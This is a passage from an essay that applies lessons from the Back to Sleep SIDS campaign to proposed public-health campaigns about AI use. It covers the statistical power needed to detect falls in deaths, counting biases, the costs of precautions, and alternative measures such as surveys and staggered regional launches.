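The last step of the calculation is probably too optimistic because it assumes that people who give up the habit are at the same risk as people who keep it, which ignores the healthy adopter effect.

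### How many deaths it takes to see a fall

Even if nothing changes, the number of deaths varies from year to year by chance. If the expected number is 100, a count of 90 or 110 would not be unusual, because the typical variation is about the square root of the expected count. A campaign's effect has to be clearly larger than this to be visible.

Suppose a country had *C* deaths in the period before a campaign and expects a fraction *r* fewer in a period of the same length afterward. The expected difference is rC, and its typical chance variation is the square root of C(2 − r). Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The difference then has to be 2.8 times the chance variation, and since 2.8 squared is 7.84,

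C = 7.84(2 − r) / r²

The table shows how many deaths this requires and how long England and Wales would take to record them. There were 1,597 SIDS deaths in 1988 and, according to The Lullaby Trust, 164 unexplained infant deaths in 2023.

| Fall to detect | Deaths needed before the campaign | Time at the 1988 rate | Time at the 2023 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47 | 11 days | 3 months |
| 20% | 353 | 12 weeks | 2 years |
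| 10% | 1,490 | 11 months | 9 years |
| 1% | 156,000 | 98 years | 950 years |

British officials could have detected a fall in SIDS deaths of about 10 percent from the 1988 level by comparing a year before the campaign with a year after it. The actual fall over four years was 67 percent, which was large enough to show up in broader statistics too. Blair (1998) writes that SIDS had caused nearly half of all British deaths between one month and one year of age, so halving SIDS deaths would cut that total by almost a quarter.

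Under the middle guess, an AI campaign would reduce all suicides by 0.48 percent. Detecting that would take about 690,000 suicides before the campaign, or 14 years of American suicides, and another 14 years of data afterward. By then the chatbots that the campaign warned about would be long out of use. Under the low guess, the required number is about 1.6 billion. Under the high guess, it is only about 1,170, which the United States records in nine days, but suicide rates also rise and fall for other reasons, so people could still dispute whether the campaign caused a fall.

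A separate count of AI-linked deaths would make the campaign's effect much easier to detect. Under the middle guess, the habit causes about 2,300 suicides a year and the campaign prevents a tenth of them. If officials could identify those 2,300 deaths, they would need about eight months of data from before the campaign to detect the drop, instead of 14 years. But nobody can identify them, because a transcript can't show whether the person would have died anyway. The 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in California are too few to show even a fall by half.

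### When better counting looks like failure

Researchers could start counting deaths in which a chatbot was at least involved. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (2025) grouped the online activities described in the written accounts in US violent death records into 12 themes. A similar study could identify chatbot involvement, but only where investigators had mentioned it.

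But a campaign would probably prompt more investigators to look for chatbot conversations. Suppose that 1,000 suicides a year follow long conversations with a chatbot about suicide, and that investigators record 5 percent of these cases, for an official count of 50. A campaign then reduces the true number to 800, but coroners and the police, having heard the advertisements, start checking phones and record 15 percent. The official count rises to 120, and a newspaper could truthfully report that recorded deaths had more than doubled since the campaign began.

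Diagnostic shift caused the opposite error for SIDS, making the campaigns look more successful than they were. To avoid being misled about AI, officials would need to start counting at least a year or two before a campaign. They should also publish the share of deaths in which anyone examined the person's conversations. In the example, that share would show that the police were searching more phones.

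### Back sleeping and the AI habits compared

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections. "Known risky act" means that researchers have identified what people should stop doing.

| | Back sleeping | Turn to a person when in distress | Call back before paying | Check medical advice | Limit an agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known risky act | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
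| Large effect | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Probably |
| Single action | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Low cost | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Same advice for all | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Stable over time | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Trusted messenger at the right moment | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Counted outcome | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |

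Back sleeping is rated "mostly" for stability because doctors at first also allowed side sleeping. Turning to a person is much harder for someone without a sympathetic friend. Suicide counts don't show what part chatbots played. Calling back rates highest among the four AI habits, and banks could improve its second-weakest rating. A bank clerk or a message in the bank's app can reach customers just as they are about to send the money, much as a nurse reaches parents just after a birth.

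Pharmacists would be good messengers for advice to check what an AI says about medicine, because they could tell customers to phone before changing a dose. But the right amount of checking depends on the question, the patient and the quality of the model. The right limits for an AI agent depend on what the user wants it to do, and the settings differ between products and change with each version. This is a reason to rely on product defaults for agents instead of a campaign.

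### What the advice would cost

Back to Sleep was cheap. CDC's *SIDS Deaths Reach New Record Low in 1997* (1998) puts federal spending on SIDS research and outreach at $44 million in fiscal year 1997. Even if the campaign had used all of that money, it would have cost about $27,000 for each of the roughly 1,630 deaths avoided in a year. This estimate leaves out what hospitals and companies spent, and the fact that babies sleep less soundly on their backs.

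The largest burden of an AI campaign could be the time it takes from users. If 1.2 billion people each spent an extra minute a week checking answers, they would spend about a billion hours a year. A death at middle age takes away perhaps 40 years, or about 234,000 waking hours. By this crude measure, the advice would have to prevent about 4,500 deaths a year to save as much time as it used. Families would not weigh a death against other people's minutes, and checking also prevents lesser harms. But the comparison shows why a daily precaution needs stronger evidence than one people take twice a year, such as calling back before making an urgent payment.

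People also lose something when they follow a warning that doesn't apply to them. A lonely person might give up a chatbot that was helping, or a patient might ignore a correct suggestion to see a doctor. *Combating Disease Mongering* criticizes health officials for embracing Rose's argument for treating whole populations but forgetting his warnings about it. A mass measure exposes everyone to its side effects, including anxiety, but benefits few people. Rose's own example was the cholesterol drug clofibrate. In a large trial, it seemed to kill more people than it saved, even though fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 each year.

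Rose therefore argued that removing an unusual exposure is probably safe, but that adding a new protective measure requires proof of safety. Calling a relative back and talking to a friend are old habits, so encouraging them is probably safe. An automated reminder in the middle of a conversation about despair is new, so it needs proof. By the same rule, doctors would have needed proof that front sleeping was safe before introducing it in countries where few babies slept that way.

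Users may also stop listening to the campaign. If one medical answer in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who asked three questions a week would get a dangerous one about once in six years. Checking all the other answers would seem pointless. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, which applies Rose's ideas to drug prevention, suggests that public support can be weak when many people must change to prevent a few cases. Frequent warnings can also make people pay less attention to the ones that matter, as happened when Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

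Rose thought that social approval motivates people better than the prospect of better health. A campaign could use this by making it normal for people to hang up and call their relatives back. A grandson who expects his grandmother to do this will not be offended when she does, and she gets some reward for the habit even if no fraudster ever phones.

### Measures to use instead of deaths

People who write rules for AI have rarely drawn on public health. Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, cites a review that found 78 themes in 638 sets of voluntary standards and similar frameworks for AI. Five concerned health, and none focused on public health. Public health researchers have long had to evaluate programs without waiting for enough deaths to measure an effect, and several of their methods would suit an AI campaign.

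The simplest way to check whether a campaign worked is to ask people what they do before and after it. British cot deaths halved between 1991 and 1992, and people credited the government's campaign. Hiley and Morley (1994), in *Evaluation of government's compaign to reduce risk of cot death*, noted that there was little evidence that parents had changed how they cared for their babies, so they compared mothers' practices before and after the campaign. Without such a survey, it is hard to tell whether a fall in deaths had some other cause. The US telephone survey was even more useful because it began two years before Back to Sleep.

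To measure the habit of turning to a person, a survey could ask people who confided in a chatbot whether they had also told anyone else. In RAND's survey of young Americans, 63 percent had not. To detect a fall to 53 percent, researchers would need about 380 such chatbot users in each round, so they would have to survey about 2,000 young people each time. That is twice as many as RAND surveyed but well within a government's means. Mock scam calls would measure the habit of calling back better than a survey would, since people may exaggerate how careful they are.

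AI companies have far larger samples. If 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, 235,000 users are enough to detect a 20 percent fall in that share, and OpenAI has several thousand times as many. But a fall would be hard to interpret, because users might have turned to a friend or stopped telling anyone, or the company might have changed its detection software. An outside auditor could address the last problem by fixing the definition in advance and running the same software on conversations from before and after the campaign. The auditor should also check a random sample by hand, because false alarms make a real fall look smaller. If two-thirds of the flagged users were not suicidal, a 20 percent fall among those who were would look like a fall of about 7 percent.

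Hospital data could help measure the more serious outcomes. CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* uses a system to which about 83 percent of US emergency departments send data, usually within a day of a visit. Suicide attempts are much more common than suicide deaths, so a change in attempts would show sooner. But the campaign might bring more people to the hospital by encouraging them to tell someone, so a rise in visits would not necessarily be a bad sign.

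Researchers could copy a study from Avon to learn what share of users have a risky habit and how dangerous it is. *Can the fall in Avon's sudden infant death rate be explained* (Wigfield, Fleming and colleagues, 1992) covered every sudden infant death in the area over 18 months and two groups of living babies. One group was every 125th baby born to residents, which showed how common each sleeping position was. The other was babies of the same age and from the same neighborhoods as those who died, which made the comparison of risk fairer. An AI study could combine a random sample of users with controls who resemble the people who came to harm.

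Comparing users with nonusers becomes harder as AI spreads. Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if nearly everyone confides in chatbots, comparing users with nonusers will miss most of the effect. Researchers would then have to compare different amounts or kinds of use, or different places and times.

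A staggered launch deliberately creates differences between places. A government could divide the country into 20 regions and start the campaign in ten of them a year before the other ten. If impersonation fraud fell by a fifth in the first ten regions and stayed level in the rest, a national trend could not explain the difference. Because the comparison regions' figures also vary by chance, detecting a fall of a fifth would require about 745 cases in each group of regions before the launch, roughly double the number in the simpler comparison. Fraud is common enough for this, but suicides linked to AI probably are not.

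The launch would have to use local channels, such as banks, schools and clinics, because social media posts and national news would carry the advice into the regions still waiting. Researchers should count victims as well as money, since one theft as large as Arup's could account for most of a region's losses. They should also use bank records alongside complaints to the police, because a campaign that makes people more alert to fraud may lead more victims to report it. A lottery should decide which regions go first, because the first regions to volunteer might already have the most active police and banks, and their fraud might have fallen without any campaign.
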